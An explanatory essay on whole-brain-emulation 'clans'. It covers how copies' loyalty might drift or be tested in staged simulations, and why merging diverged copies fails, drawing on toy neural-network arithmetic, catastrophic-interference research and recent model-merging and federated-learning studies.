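Shulman cites a 2007 debate between Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes for the worry that copies' values would change as their experiences differed. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007) discusses the slightly different question of whether society should treat a clan as one very rich person or as many poor ones. Hanson leaned towards treating copies separately, because they would "diverge quickly enough". Hughes agreed, except for copies so tightly networked that they never develop separate identities. He also mentioned David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which copies last only 48 hours but still develop a conflict of interest, agonising over whether they have their own right to life.

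Elsewhere in the debate, Hanson assumed that copies would be loyal. He imagined a law that sets the minimum wage for an upload at $100 a year when the hardware costs $1. A businessman called John Smith needs 10,000 employees. He can hire them legally for about $1 million a year, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. Hanson presumed that the copies would not complain.

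This seems right for the first day, when John's copies all want what John wants (assuming he would be content to work for nothing in a hidden computer). But the secret is safe only if every copy keeps it. Suppose that after a while each copy has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of informing the authorities in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is then about 63%, so a degree of drift that hardly matters for most work could ruin a conspiracy.

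Hanson's book nevertheless predicts that ems will trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. The obvious reason is that copies share memories from before they were copied. The chemist remembers what the statistician was tempted to do at 25 and why she didn't, whereas a twin has to be told. Selection could also make copies more loyal. Caplan argues that employers would mostly copy the most docile people they could find, so their choice of whom to copy would settle the question of loyalty. But Hanson expects the market to favour people who value life even when it is hard, and they may be the least willing to let a technician end their lives.

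Hanson expects clans to protect trust by avoiding situations where their members argue, compete or even meet directly, which makes more sense if familiarity alone is not enough to sustain it. Trust within clans would also cause problems for outsiders. He expects clan nepotism to be a bigger problem than family nepotism is now, and in *Rules*, a chapter of his book, he suggests that law may need extra protection from clans because they could form more effective coalitions than families do.

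### Testing a snapshot for loyalty

A clan could test its copies' loyalties to some extent before relying on them. Shulman proposes testing copies of a saved emulation with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the software. All copies of one snapshot start with the same motives, so test results for some should apply to the others.

Suppose the clan wants to know whether the chemist would sell its secrets. It starts a thousand copies from one snapshot and puts each in a convincing simulated office, where somebody offers her a bribe. In some versions the bribe is large, in others she has just lost a promotion, and in others the buyer threatens her friends. For the real work, the clan then starts fresh copies from the same snapshot, which have no memory of the tests. Nobody can test a human employee like this, because she would remember the first fake bribe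 when the second one came.

The thousand tests have to differ, or at least use different random noise, or they would amount to one test. If they are properly varied and nobody takes the bribe, the clan can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000. In a workforce of a million, that still allows for up to 3,000 traitors. The figure also holds only if the staged bribes are typical of the real ones.

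Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional tests of this kind, in simulations they can't tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially well. This makes the tests useful for deterring bad behavior but less accurate as a measure of loyalty, since a copy who refuses a bribe because she thinks it's fake may take one she knows is real.

Even a perfect test would apply only to the snapshot and to copies very like it. The chemist who passed may have joined a rival faction a year later. The clan can keep testing her, or end her before she has time to change, but Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that finding and removing differences in values could be expensive. Investigating afterwards is easier. *Rules* mentions that courts could use an archived copy from just before a crucial event to establish what somebody knew and intended.

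Copies from one snapshot also share its flaws. A particular threat or piece of flattery will work on a few at most of a hundred different employees, because their weaknesses differ. If it works on one fresh copy of the chemist, it will probably work on nearly all of them. A rival who stole a single copy could run the same sort of tests to find out what makes her give in, then use that on every copy at once. Drift offers some protection, because copies who have lived apart are less likely to fail in the same way.

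The clan also can't simply restore the chemist's old loyalties while keeping what she has learned. Hanson doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it, and thinks that parts of a system that adapt to different circumstances may also come to have different values. If a year in the laboratory has made the chemist more skilled and less loyal, going back to Monday's snapshot would undo both changes.

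## What merging would mean, and why adding brain changes together fails

Merging would combine two or more copies that have lived apart since a branch point into one mind that has what each of them learned, without having to study any of it. For example, one researcher would have what the chemist learned in a year and what the statistician learned in theirs.

Several easier options fall short of merging. The clan could run both copies for a year and keep the better one, but it would lose everything the other had learned. Hanson points out in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the copy who does best on average across several jobs may be much worse at each job than the copy who specialised in it. The clan could also keep both copies, which would preserve what each had learned but leave it with two minds. Or the chemist could teach the statistician, which would produce one mind with both subjects,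 but only after a lot of study.

Two specialists who talk to each other can do most of what a merged researcher could, but Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, give an example of what they might miss. Suppose only a person with deep knowledge of both economics and physics would notice a certain connection between them. An economist and a physicist could find it by explaining their subjects to each other at length, but they would first have to suspect that doing so was worth the time.

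### How to tell whether a merge worked

A clan that believed it had merged the chemist and the statistician could check four things:

- She has both sets of skills. On her first day she should plan a synthesis about as well as the chemist and design a trial about as well as the statistician.
- She keeps what both copies had before. She should still speak her native language, ride a bicycle and remember her doctorate. The copies shared thirty or forty years and spent only one apart, so a merge that damaged the shared part would do more harm than good.
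- She knows which memories came from where.
- She is sane, and stays sane for months. Sotala and Valpola say that nobody knows what kind of merging process would ensure this.

The merged researcher would remember two versions of every day for a year, so she would need to know where each memory came from. Sandberg (1998), in the mailing-list post *Re: Uploading*, warned that merging two networks could garble the order of their experiences, making a question like "What did you do last Tuesday?" very hard to answer. The right answer for our researcher is that she spent Tuesday both in the laboratory and at a conference. If she instead remembers one confused day, she may think she told her colleagues about a failed experiment when she only told some people at the conference. She would also have trouble working out why she believes things, because she couldn't trace a belief back to its evidence.

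### Merging brains like documents

Programmers merge edited files every day. Two people take the same draft, and one rewrites page 2 while the other rewrites page 9. A program lists how each version differs from the original, then applies both lists to the original, so the result contains both people's work.

Messick (2010), in *Copying and merging awareness*, proposed doing this with uploads. Each copy would keep a record of its changes to the shared snapshot, and someone would later apply both records to that snapshot. Messick expected that merging synapse strengths would merge the long-term memories. Similarly, Sotala and Valpola say that if an upload spreads its memories across its synapses as a brain does, sharing memories means combining the changes to those synapses.

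The arithmetic would be easy. If a connection has a strength of 5 in Monday's snapshot, and a year later has a strength of 7 in the chemist and 4 in the statistician, the changes are +2 and −1, and the merged connection has a strength of 6. A computer could do this for every synapse in the brain.

This works for documents because a sentence on page 2 usually means the same thing regardless of what is on page 9. But merging can fail even for text. Suppose one programmer renames a function throughout a program while another, working from the old version, adds a line that calls the function by its old name. The merging software detects no conflict because the edits are on different lines, but the merged program crashes, even though each edit was correct for the version its author was working on.

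In a brain, a single connection probably helps to store many things, and a single memory involves many connections, so knowledge of chemistry is not stored separately from everything else. Most changes are therefore more like the renamed function than the rewritten page.

### An example with two connections

A network with two inputs, one output and a connection from each input to the output is enough to show what goes wrong. Each connection has a strength, or weight. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so with weights (*v*, *w*), the input (*a*, *b*) gives *av* + *bw*. Both weights start at zero, so the common ancestor outputs 0 for every input. When the network makes an error in training, each weight changes in proportion to its input until the output is correct.

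Copy 1 learns that the input (1, 0) should give 1. Only the first connection receives a signal, so only the first weight changes, and the weights become (1, 0). Copy 2 learns that the input (0.6, 0.8) should give 1, and its weights become (0.6, 0.8). These weights give the right output because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.

Adding both changes to the ancestor gives weights of (1.6, 0.8). The merged network then outputs 1.6 for the first input and 0.96 + 0.64 = 1.6 for the second. Averaging the two copies instead gives weights of (0.8, 0.4), which produce 0.8 for both inputs. Both methods get both lessons wrong, although each copy had learned its own lesson exactly.

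Two weights are enough to store both lessons, because (1, 0.5) gives the right answer to both inputs. But copy 2's lesson also changed the first connection, so copy 2 answers 0.6 when shown (1, 0), an input it has never seen. Adding its changes to copy 1's therefore raises copy 1's answer to that input from 1 to 1.6. The extra 0.6 measures how much the two lessons overlap. The table shows what happens when copy 2 learns a different input, still with a correct answer of 1.

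| Copy 2's input | Overlap | Answer to both inputs after adding | Answer to both inputs after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If copy 2's input is (0, 1), the lessons use separate connections and adding works perfectly. If both copies have learned the same lesson, averaging works perfectly, but adding counts the lesson twice. If the lessons partly overlap, neither method works. The chemist and the statistician would have lessons of all three kinds. They might both learn the new director's name, only the chemist would learn to purify a solvent, and much of what they learned about designing experiments would partly overlap.

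The result of merging depends on how far the lessons share connections. Every row of the table involves the same amount of data, two lessons in two weights, so more storage or a faster link between the copies would make no difference.

### Finding the right weights

A network that trains on both inputs will find (1, 0.5). In this example, adding the changes and multiplying the result by 0.625 gives the same weights, but only because both correct answers are 1. If the correct answer to copy 2's input were 2, copy 2's weights would become (1.2, 1.6), and a network with both changes added would answer 2.2 to the first input and 2.6 to the second. No single multiplier turns those into the correct answers, 1 and 2, which require weights of (1, 1.75).

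An engineer who knew the overlap and the correct answers could calculate these weights without any training. For two lessons, the calculation is school algebra. For a year of lessons, she would need to know how much each thing the chemist learned overlaps with each thing the statistician learned. She can't get this from the snapshots, because they show only the total change in each connection, which combines the effects of thousands of lessons with the random fluctuations that happen anyway.

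Sotala and Valpola cite Shulman's suggestion that emulations willing to let someone experiment on them and delete the failures could help overcome many technical problems. With enough such volunteers, a clan could quickly find the best single multiplier for the added changes by trying 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.7, and keeping whichever merged researcher did best on the tests. But the lessons overlap by different amounts, so one multiplier can't be right for all of them, and there are far too many synapses to adjust each one blindly. If the engineers used the test results to work out which way to move each connection, they would be training the merged brain on both subjects.

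Unrelated lessons would interfere much less in a real brain than in the example's two-weight network. Unrelated patterns spread over a million inputs would typically overlap by only about 0.001, and adding a thousand of them would disturb an answer by about 3%. If everything the statistician learned were unrelated to everything the chemist learned, adding the changes might come close to working. But it would do the most damage to related knowledge, which is also the knowledge that makes merging the two worthwhile.

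### Catastrophic interference

The same overlap causes trouble when a single network learns one thing after another. Suppose copy 1, with weights (1, 0), then learns copy 2's lesson. It already answers 0.6 to the new input, so it needs another 0.4, and its weights move to (1.24, 0.32). The new answer is right, but it now answers 1.24 to the old input instead of 1. Correcting that lowers its answer to the new input to about 0.86. If it keeps alternating between the two lessons, the errors shrink and the weights approach (1, 0.5).

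McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 how bad this can get in larger networks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They taught a network the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got all of them right. Then they taught it the corresponding sums with 2. Within five rounds of the new training, the network got only 20% of the old sums right. After another five it got 1% right, and after 15 it got none.

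People usually forget more gradually than this. Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs interfered with people's memory of the old ones, but fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting in their network "catastrophic interference" to distinguish it from this ordinary interference.

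The damage may also be less complete than it looks. According to French's review, later experiments found that a network that seems to have forgotten everything can often, though not always, relearn it very quickly. A badly merged chemist might likewise fail her exam, then recover her knowledge after a short revision course. This wouldn't count as merging, because she would have to study, but it would be much faster than learning chemistry from scratch.

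### Why not store everything separately?

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) argued that overlap is the direct cause of this kind of forgetting, and tested the idea by reducing the overlap. While training a small network with eight units in its middle layer, he repeatedly made the most active of these units a little more active and the others a little less so, which concentrated each memory in fewer units. The network learned 11 associations and then a new one, and French counted how many rounds of training it needed to recover one of the old associations. An ordinary network needed 330 rounds on average, compared with 81 when each memory was concentrated in one unit and 53 when it was concentrated in two. With four units, the benefit disappeared.

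A network can't avoid overlap altogether, because it needs overlap to generalise. French compares two extremes, a look-up table and a network that spreads each fact over all its connections. The table stores each fact in its own row, so you can add new rows without disturbing the old ones, but it has no answer for a case that isn't in it. The network can give a sensible answer to a new input because that input resembles old ones. Two look-up tables would be easy to merge, whereas copies of a chemist are hard to merge because of the shared connections that let her guess how an unfamiliar compound will behave from what she knows of similar ones.

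Some memories that overlap can still be merged by addition. French describes a design by Pentti Kanerva called sparse distributed memory, which has a million storage locations and writes each new pattern to about a thousand of them. Writing a pattern adds 1 to some of the counters at those locations and subtracts 1 from others, whatever they already contain. If two copies stored different patterns, you could add their changes together and get exactly the memory that a single copy would have had after storing everything. But the merged memory might be too full. Kanerva's design starts to fail at somewhat under 100,000 patterns, so if two copies had each stored 60,000 new ones, both would work well until they were merged.

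Kanerva's memory makes the same change for a given pattern every time, while the two-weight network changes only enough to correct its error. Adding changes together therefore works for the first kind of learning but not the second. Brains seem to learn in both ways. The rule that strengthens or weakens a connection depending on the order in which its neurons fire looks more like Kanerva's, but people also clearly learn from their mistakes, and they learn less from a lesson they mostly know already.

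### How brains seem to protect old memories

The best-known explanation of why people avoid catastrophic interference is the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly published in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and keeps recent experiences fairly separate. The neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and stores knowledge in overlapping form. The hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex a little at a time, mixed with older material. This is much like alternating between two lessons in small steps in the two-weight network.

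If the theory is right, a year of learning chemistry changes the neocortex through thousands of small adjustments, each of which depends on what the neocortex already contained. To combine that year properly with a year of statistics, one brain would have to work through the chemist's and the statistician's experiences mixed together. SelfAwarePatterns' *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) suggests that one copy could record all the signals arriving from its senses and another could play them back. But the second copy would have to live through the recording, feeling the effects of actions it hadn't chosen. The statistician would need a subjective year to receive the chemist's year this way, and would probably do better to study chemistry from a textbook.

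Sandberg doubted that the most recent memories would be easier to merge, even though the hippocampus keeps them more separate. He thought the wiring of the hippocampus most likely changes during a single day, which would make merging two hippocampi "very non-trivial". The high turnover of hippocampal spines in mice fits his guess.

Some evidence suggests that animals are not always protected from new learning erasing old learning. French's review describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They took as long to switch back as they had taken to switch the first time, as if learning the new delay had wiped out the old one. Other rats learned both delays during the same period and could then switch quickly between them. French infers that these rats had stored the delays differently. If so, merging would be harder, because a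 copy that knows the 40-second delay and a copy that knows the 8-second delay might both lack anything resembling the memory of an animal that learned the two together.

*Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning a movement task suffered catastrophic interference under some conditions and seemed immune to it under others. The results suggest that motor skills can consolidate, becoming harder for later learning to undo. So the chemist's skill with glassware might survive her next course better once it has had time to consolidate. That doesn't mean it would survive a merge, which changes all the connections at once and gives the brain no chance to adjust.

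The most encouraging result for merging concerns networks that already know a lot. McRae and Hetherington found that if a subject is regular enough and a network has first trained on a random sample of it, later learning no longer causes catastrophic interference. The network has already learned the general pattern, so new examples mostly fit what it knows. Copies of an adult researcher would start with decades of knowledge. If both spent the year on familiar kinds of problems in their field, their changes might interfere much less than if each had taken up a new subject. However, McRae and Hetherington studied one network learning in sequence, and nobody has tried the equivalent with two brains.

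### Connections that only one copy has

The two-weight example also assumes that both copies have the same connections. Brains grow new synapses and lose old ones, and Messick notes that forming a long-term memory may create extra synapses between neurons that are already connected.

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses at the branch point. Over the year, each copy independently loses 200 of them and grows 200 new ones. If the engineers apply every loss and every gain, the merged neuron keeps 640 of the original synapses and gets 400 new ones, which makes 1,040. That total is close to the original, but the chemist was still using 800 of the original synapses, and 160 of those are gone because the statistician lost them. The statistician's brain had a year to adjust to each loss, perhaps by strengthening something else, but the chemist's brain made no such adjustment.

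The engineers could instead remove a synapse only if both copies had lost it. The neuron would then have 1,360 synapses, over a third more than it had in either copy, and it might fire far too easily. The engineers could weaken all of its synapses to compensate, but that would also weaken the ones that were already right.

### Contradictory beliefs

Even if engineers solved all of this and could move any memory from one copy to another, they would still have to decide what to do when the copies disagree.

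The statistician might read philosophy and conclude that the clan's research is wrong, while the chemist becomes more certain that it is right. In the two-weight network, this is like copy 1 learning that (1, 0) should give 1 and copy 2 learning that it should give −1. Adding and averaging both produce weights of (0, 0), so the merged network outputs 0, just as the ancestor did before either copy learned anything. If beliefs worked this way, the merged researcher would have no opinion about the research, even though both copies had thought hard about it for a year.

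When two people have rewritten the same sentence differently, software for merging documents marks the conflict and asks the user to choose. A clan could try something similar by merging only copies who don't disagree about anything important. But the engineers would have to interview both copies to find the disagreements, because comparing synapses wouldn't reveal them. If the copies did disagree, it isn't obvious who should choose between their views, because the merged person who would live with the choice wouldn't exist yet.

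Disagreements about facts are the easier kind to resolve. If the chemist thinks a catalyst is safe and the statistician has seen evidence that it isn't, a merged researcher who remembers both sets of reasons can weigh them, provided she knows which reasons belong to which belief. People do this whenever they change their minds, but they usually know which view came later and why they gave up the earlier one. The merged researcher would currently hold both views, and would be convinced of each after a year of believing it.

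Disagreements about values may have no such solution. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge because both want to promote communism, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and might want to split again. Merging could also produce new preferences that neither mind had and nobody predicted. But Sotala and Valpola also point out that ordinary people have many contradictory preferences and often struggle to choose between them. A merged mind could likewise have some contradictory preferences and still count as sane, but it would have to be consistent enough to make a plan and still want to carry it out the next day.

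It would help if the clan could leave out the unwelcome beliefs, which for the statistician would mean merging the statistics without the philosophy. But this is harder than merging everything, because skills and values are hard to separate. Messick imagines something similar for dull work, where a copy does the job and the original gets back only the briefest impression of it, together with any skill that would make the job go better next time.

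### Whether a common ancestor makes merging easier

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds. A billion copies of an AI program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knew whatever any of them had learned in the last hour. But Bostrom says that direct memory transfer requires a standard format, so easy swapping "would not be possible among first-generation whole brain emulations".

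His reason is that each brain develops its own way of representing things. Which neurons come to represent a concept depends on that brain's experiences, its genes and chance, so a simple list matching the neurons in one brain with those in another would not let thoughts pass between them.

This argument is good for two strangers but weaker for copies, because copies start out with the common format that Bostrom says is missing. The chemist and the statistician were identical at the branch point, so the same neurons represented their mother in both, and an engineer could match the two brains neuron by neuron. Bostrom also rules out only easy swapping, and only for the first generation.

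A common format is not enough. In the two-weight example, each connection meant the same thing in both copies and every weight started at zero, yet adding the copies' changes still failed. The general reason, according to SelfAwarePatterns, is that learning changes a network relative to its current state, so the same change has a different effect in each copy as they diverge. When copy 2 learned its lesson from scratch, its weights changed by (0.6, 0.8). When copy 1 learned the same lesson after its own, its weights changed by only (0.24, 0.32). Copy 2's changes were correct for the ancestor's weights, but copy 1's weights were no longer the same as the ancestor's. The common format also decays with time, because neurons gradually change what they respond to.

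Both problems are smaller if the copies merge often. Suppose each copy in the two-weight example corrects only a tenth of its error before the engineers add the two changes and load the result into both copies. After one round, the shared network answers 0.16 to both inputs. Each copy then practises its own lesson again from the shared weights and corrects a tenth of the remaining error. After 20 rounds, the network answers 0.97 to both inputs, and its weights are very close to (1, 0.5). Adding the changes now works because neither copy moves far from the shared weights before the next merge.

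Nobody knows how short the rounds would have to be for a brain. The example also lets each copy practise its lesson repeatedly, whereas people remember some things after a single experience. Copies who merge every hour spend no more than an hour apart, so the clan would have to start merging before the chemist and the statistician had become specialists. Messick's alternative is the extreme case, in which both copies change the same synapses as they learn. Each correction would then build on all the earlier ones, but the two copies would share one long-term memory from the start.

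## What artificial neural networks show about merging

Artificial neural networks are the only learning systems that anyone has copied exactly, trained separately and then recombined. They are much simpler than brains, but they can show how much a shared starting point helps with merging.

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the case of the chemist and the statistician. The researchers took two copies of a small language model, a network that learns by predicting text, and trained one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. They then combined the copies by averaging. When each copy had read a billion tokens (words or parts of words), merging them did no harm. The researchers then continued the training at five times the learning rate, so that the same text changed the connections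 more. Within another billion tokens, both copies had improved at their own subjects, but the merged network scored 35.8% on six general tests, compared with 56.1% for the model both copies had started from.

A billion tokens is about 750 million English words, which would take someone reading eight hours a day some 17 years. So the copies could have a lot of separate experience and still merge harmlessly. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at the original learning rate, merging would have become risky only after each copy had read about 7.5 billion tokens. The risk seems to depend more on how much the connections have changed than on how much the copies have read.

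"Harmless" is a low standard, though, because it means that the merged network did about as well as its ancestor on general tests, such as school maths problems. A merged researcher could meet it by being exactly as she was on Monday morning, with no memory of either year.

### Averaging, adding and pruning

The simplest way to merge two networks is to average their weights. If these are *W*₁ and *W*₂, the merged network has weights

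*W* = (*W*₁ + *W*₂) / 2

Wortsman and colleagues' work on averaging fine-tuned networks (networks given extra training for a particular job) dates from 2022. In 2023, Ilharco and colleagues introduced "task vectors", which are the changes that a copy has made since the branch point. If *W*₀ is the shared starting point, the first copy's task vector is *T*₁ = *W*₁ − *W*₀, and the merged network is

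*W* = *W*₀ + *s*(*T*₁ + *T*₂)

Setting *s* to 1 adds both copies' changes in full, and setting it to ½ gives the average again. Engineers usually try several values and keep the one that performs best in tests.

Later methods throw away some of the changes before combining the rest. Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, describe two of the best known:

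- TIES drops each copy's smallest changes, then holds a vote on whether each weight should go up or down. Suppose three copies changed a weight by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1. The increases add up to more than the decrease, so TIES ignores the −0.1 and averages the other two to get +0.25.
- DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the ones that remain. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by ten, so that the expected total stays the same.

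These methods all assume that a given weight does the same job in every copy, which isn't true of networks trained from different random starts. Swapping two neurons in a middle layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Even a layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and two networks trained from different starts will almost certainly end up with different ones. Git Re-Basin, published by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa in 2023, therefore reorders one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging.

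Copies of an emulation start with their neurons matched, so they would need reordering only after representational drift, and even then it may not be enough. If drift resembles a rotation, a neuron's old role may be divided among many others, and no reordering can undo that.

### Repairing a failed merge

Lee and colleagues also merged two existing specialists made from the same base model, one for mathematics and one for programming. They added at most a quarter of each specialist's changes to the base model, and the merged network was still much worse than either specialist. They then tried their own repair method, PRISM, which averages the changes, shrinks them all and deletes those too small to survive the shrinking. The table shows the percentage of problems each network solved.

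| Test | Maths specialist | Programming specialist | Averaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 83.8 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 82.4 |
| Harder maths | 53.6 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 30.2 |
| Programming | 34.1 | 59.8 | 13.4 | 51.2 |

The repaired network is much better than the averaged one, but it is worse at programming than the programming specialist and worse at harder maths than both specialists. This is because PRISM discards almost everything the specialists learned. It changes only 0.1% of the weights it could change, and the overall size of its changes is 2.2% of that of the changes in the plain average. Simply shrinking all the averaged changes to the same overall size produced a network that did about as well on the general tests, though somewhat worse at programming.

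If a clan repaired a failed merge this way, it would get back someone very close to Monday's researcher. She would be sane and remember her childhood, but she would have lost most of the chemistry and statistics.

The study is more useful as a way to predict failure. Lee and colleagues compare how each weight changed in each copy. If a weight changed by +2 in one copy and −1 in the other, the average change is 0.5 and the variance around it is 2.25. They average this variance over all the weights they plan to merge to get a number *I*. Their risk score for *K* copies is

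*c* × √(*I* / *K*)

where *c* is the fraction of the averaged change that they plan to apply. They tried 22 merges, of which seven did serious damage. Five of those seven had scores above a fixed threshold, and none of the 15 harmless merges did. The calculation takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, so a clan with access to its copies' connections could in principle monitor a similar number and merge before it got too high.

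One of the two failures that the score missed was a merge of the programming specialist with a later version of itself. Although the two networks had much in common, the merged one scored 39.3% on the general tests, compared with 68.1% for the base model. Both had probably moved a long way from the base in the same direction, and the merge applied only half of that shared change, leaving the merged network partway between the base and the two specialists. A badly scaled merge of brain copies could likewise lose things that both copies had learned.

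### Merging more than two copies

Adding more copies generally makes merging harder. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of a model, each on a different language task, and merged them, then repeated this with seven other models. Merging by simple averaging lost between 14% and 29% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy, depending on the model, and none of the four other methods reliably did better. The losses differed greatly between tasks. In one merge, accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, while accuracy at identifying what a pronoun refers to fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

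They also merged 25 random groups of eight specialists from a public collection. Only one group lost 10% or less on every skill, and about two-thirds of the groups lost more than 30% on at least one skill.

Cao and colleagues found that clashes between weight changes, such as one copy raising a weight that another lowered, hardly predicted which merges would fail. Differences in the networks' internal activity predicted failure much better. Lee and colleagues, whose score uses only weights, also found that the share of clashing signs did not help predict failure, but in their merges the size of the changes separated failures from successes almost perfectly. The two findings are consistent because the weight measures that predicted poorly for Cao and colleagues were ratios and angles, which ignore the size of the changes.

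Cao and colleagues offer a mathematical limit as well. Let Δ be the greatest distance between the internal representations that different specialists have of the same thing, and *d* the number of dimensions of those representations. They argue that blending the specialists can't reduce the squared error below

Δ² × *d* / (2(*d* + 1))

In one dimension this limit is Δ²/4. If one copy represents something as 0 and the other as 10, the best compromise is 5, which is wrong by 5 for both. The limit approaches Δ²/2 with many dimensions and many specialists who all disagree with one another. For two copies, the midpoint always gives Δ²/4. The limit applies only to methods that settle on some blend of the originals, so it would not apply to a mind that could hold both representations and use each where it belongs.

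Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, likewise derive an upper bound on merging and conclude that each additional specialist contributes less. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern from experiments with up to nine specialists, where five or six were enough for 85–90% of the possible gain. It also found that larger models merge more easily. This is partly because larger models are better at everything, but they also needed fewer specialists to get close to their best result.

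*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) reports that all the merging methods it compared did about equally well at 64 billion weights. It suggests this is because a very large network has far more weights than its training data can fill, so conflicts matter less. That is mildly encouraging for brains, which have a great many synapses for each bit a person can show they remember.

Even a successful merge may not let the researcher see connections between chemistry and statistics that neither copy could see alone. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes tests in which merged networks had to combine skills in ways that none of the original networks had. In those tests, the gains reported for many merging methods shrank substantially or disappeared.

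### Merging early and often

Merging works much better when copies never get far apart. In DiLoCo, a training method, several copies of a network train separately for a set number of steps. A computer then averages their changes, uses the result to update a shared network, and loads that network back into every copy. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary training, in which the processors combine their results at every step. Both methods used the same total amount of text, so each of eight copies trained on only an eighth of it. The table shows how much DiLoCo raised or lowered the network's prediction error when the copies merged every 30 steps.

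| Weights in the network | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

This does pool the copies' learning, since the shared network ends up almost as good as one that has read everything, although no copy has. Charles and colleagues also tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that error rose with the interval, but less in larger networks. A later version, Decoupled DiLoCo, trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States and matched the quality of training in a single data centre, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

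But DiLoCo's copies all train on random portions of the same text, so none of them specializes. Federated learning is a harder test, in which phones, hospitals or other "clients" each train a copy of a shared network on their own data. A server then averages the results and sends the new network back. Researchers can vary how similar the clients' data are. In the most uneven arrangements, most of a client's examples come from a few categories.

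The results vary a great deal:

- *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) compared plain averaging with a new method on two sets of traffic signs, with 20 clients. On the most uneven data, plain averaging was behind by 18.66 and 28.75 percentage points, and the gap was smaller when the clients' data were more alike.
- In *SafeLM* (2026), 50 clients learned to recognise attacks in internet traffic. Accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 94.2% as their data became very uneven.
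- Park, Yeo and Lee (2025), in *OvA-LP*, divided 100 kinds of image among 100 clients. Two existing methods kept 10.1% and 34.5% of the accuracy that they had when the clients' data were alike. A new method kept 95.9%.
- *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning* (2026) started from a network that already knew a lot about images. Plain averaging still reached 93.8% accuracy on very uneven data.

The last two results suggest what helps merging. The network in *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning* already had most of the knowledge it needed, so its copies had less to change. *FedSODA* (2025) also reports only a slight drop for language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, trained by ten clients with uneven data. An emulated adult's existing knowledge should help her copies in the same way. Park and colleagues went further and let clients change only the network's final layer. The equivalent for an emulation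 would be to let the copies learn in only one small part of the brain. Nobody knows which part to choose, and copies restricted in this way might not learn much chemistry.

Averaging also weakens whatever only a few copies have learned. When a thousand copies are averaged, a change made by only one of them shrinks to a thousandth of its size. In *SafeLM*, the rarer and more easily confused kinds of attack suffered most from uneven data. If a clan of a thousand averaged all its members every evening, what everyone had learned would survive, but what only the chemist had learned would nearly vanish. Adding the changes instead would preserve what she learned but count every shared lesson a thousand times.

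Merging can also be unfair to individual copies. In *FedAvgIm* (2026), which trained networks to model electrical equipment at several sites, most copies in the most dissimilar group did better with merging than alone, but one was left with a large error. *FedEve* (2025) found an extremely uneven case in which the copies' drift did almost no harm by itself. More of the damage came from different copies taking part in each round, which moved the shared network towards whichever ones were included.

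Udandarao and colleagues studied a model that had to learn 20 tasks one after another. When they trained a fresh copy of the original for each task and merged all the copies, the merged model scored 54.6% on a combined measure of new learning and old knowledge. A single network trained on each task in turn, while reviewing earlier material, scored 59.1%. The best merging strategy started each new copy from a running average of all the earlier ones, and it still worked on sequences of 50 and 100 tasks. The merging formula made little difference. For a clan, this suggests starting new copies from the latest merged mind instead of returning to Monday's snapshot each time.

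### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that this kind of sharing gives digital minds a decisive advantage over biological ones. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he points out that thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. A brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own hardware, so it can pass that knowledge on only by getting another brain to imitate what it does, and Hinton describes such education as "a slow and painful process".

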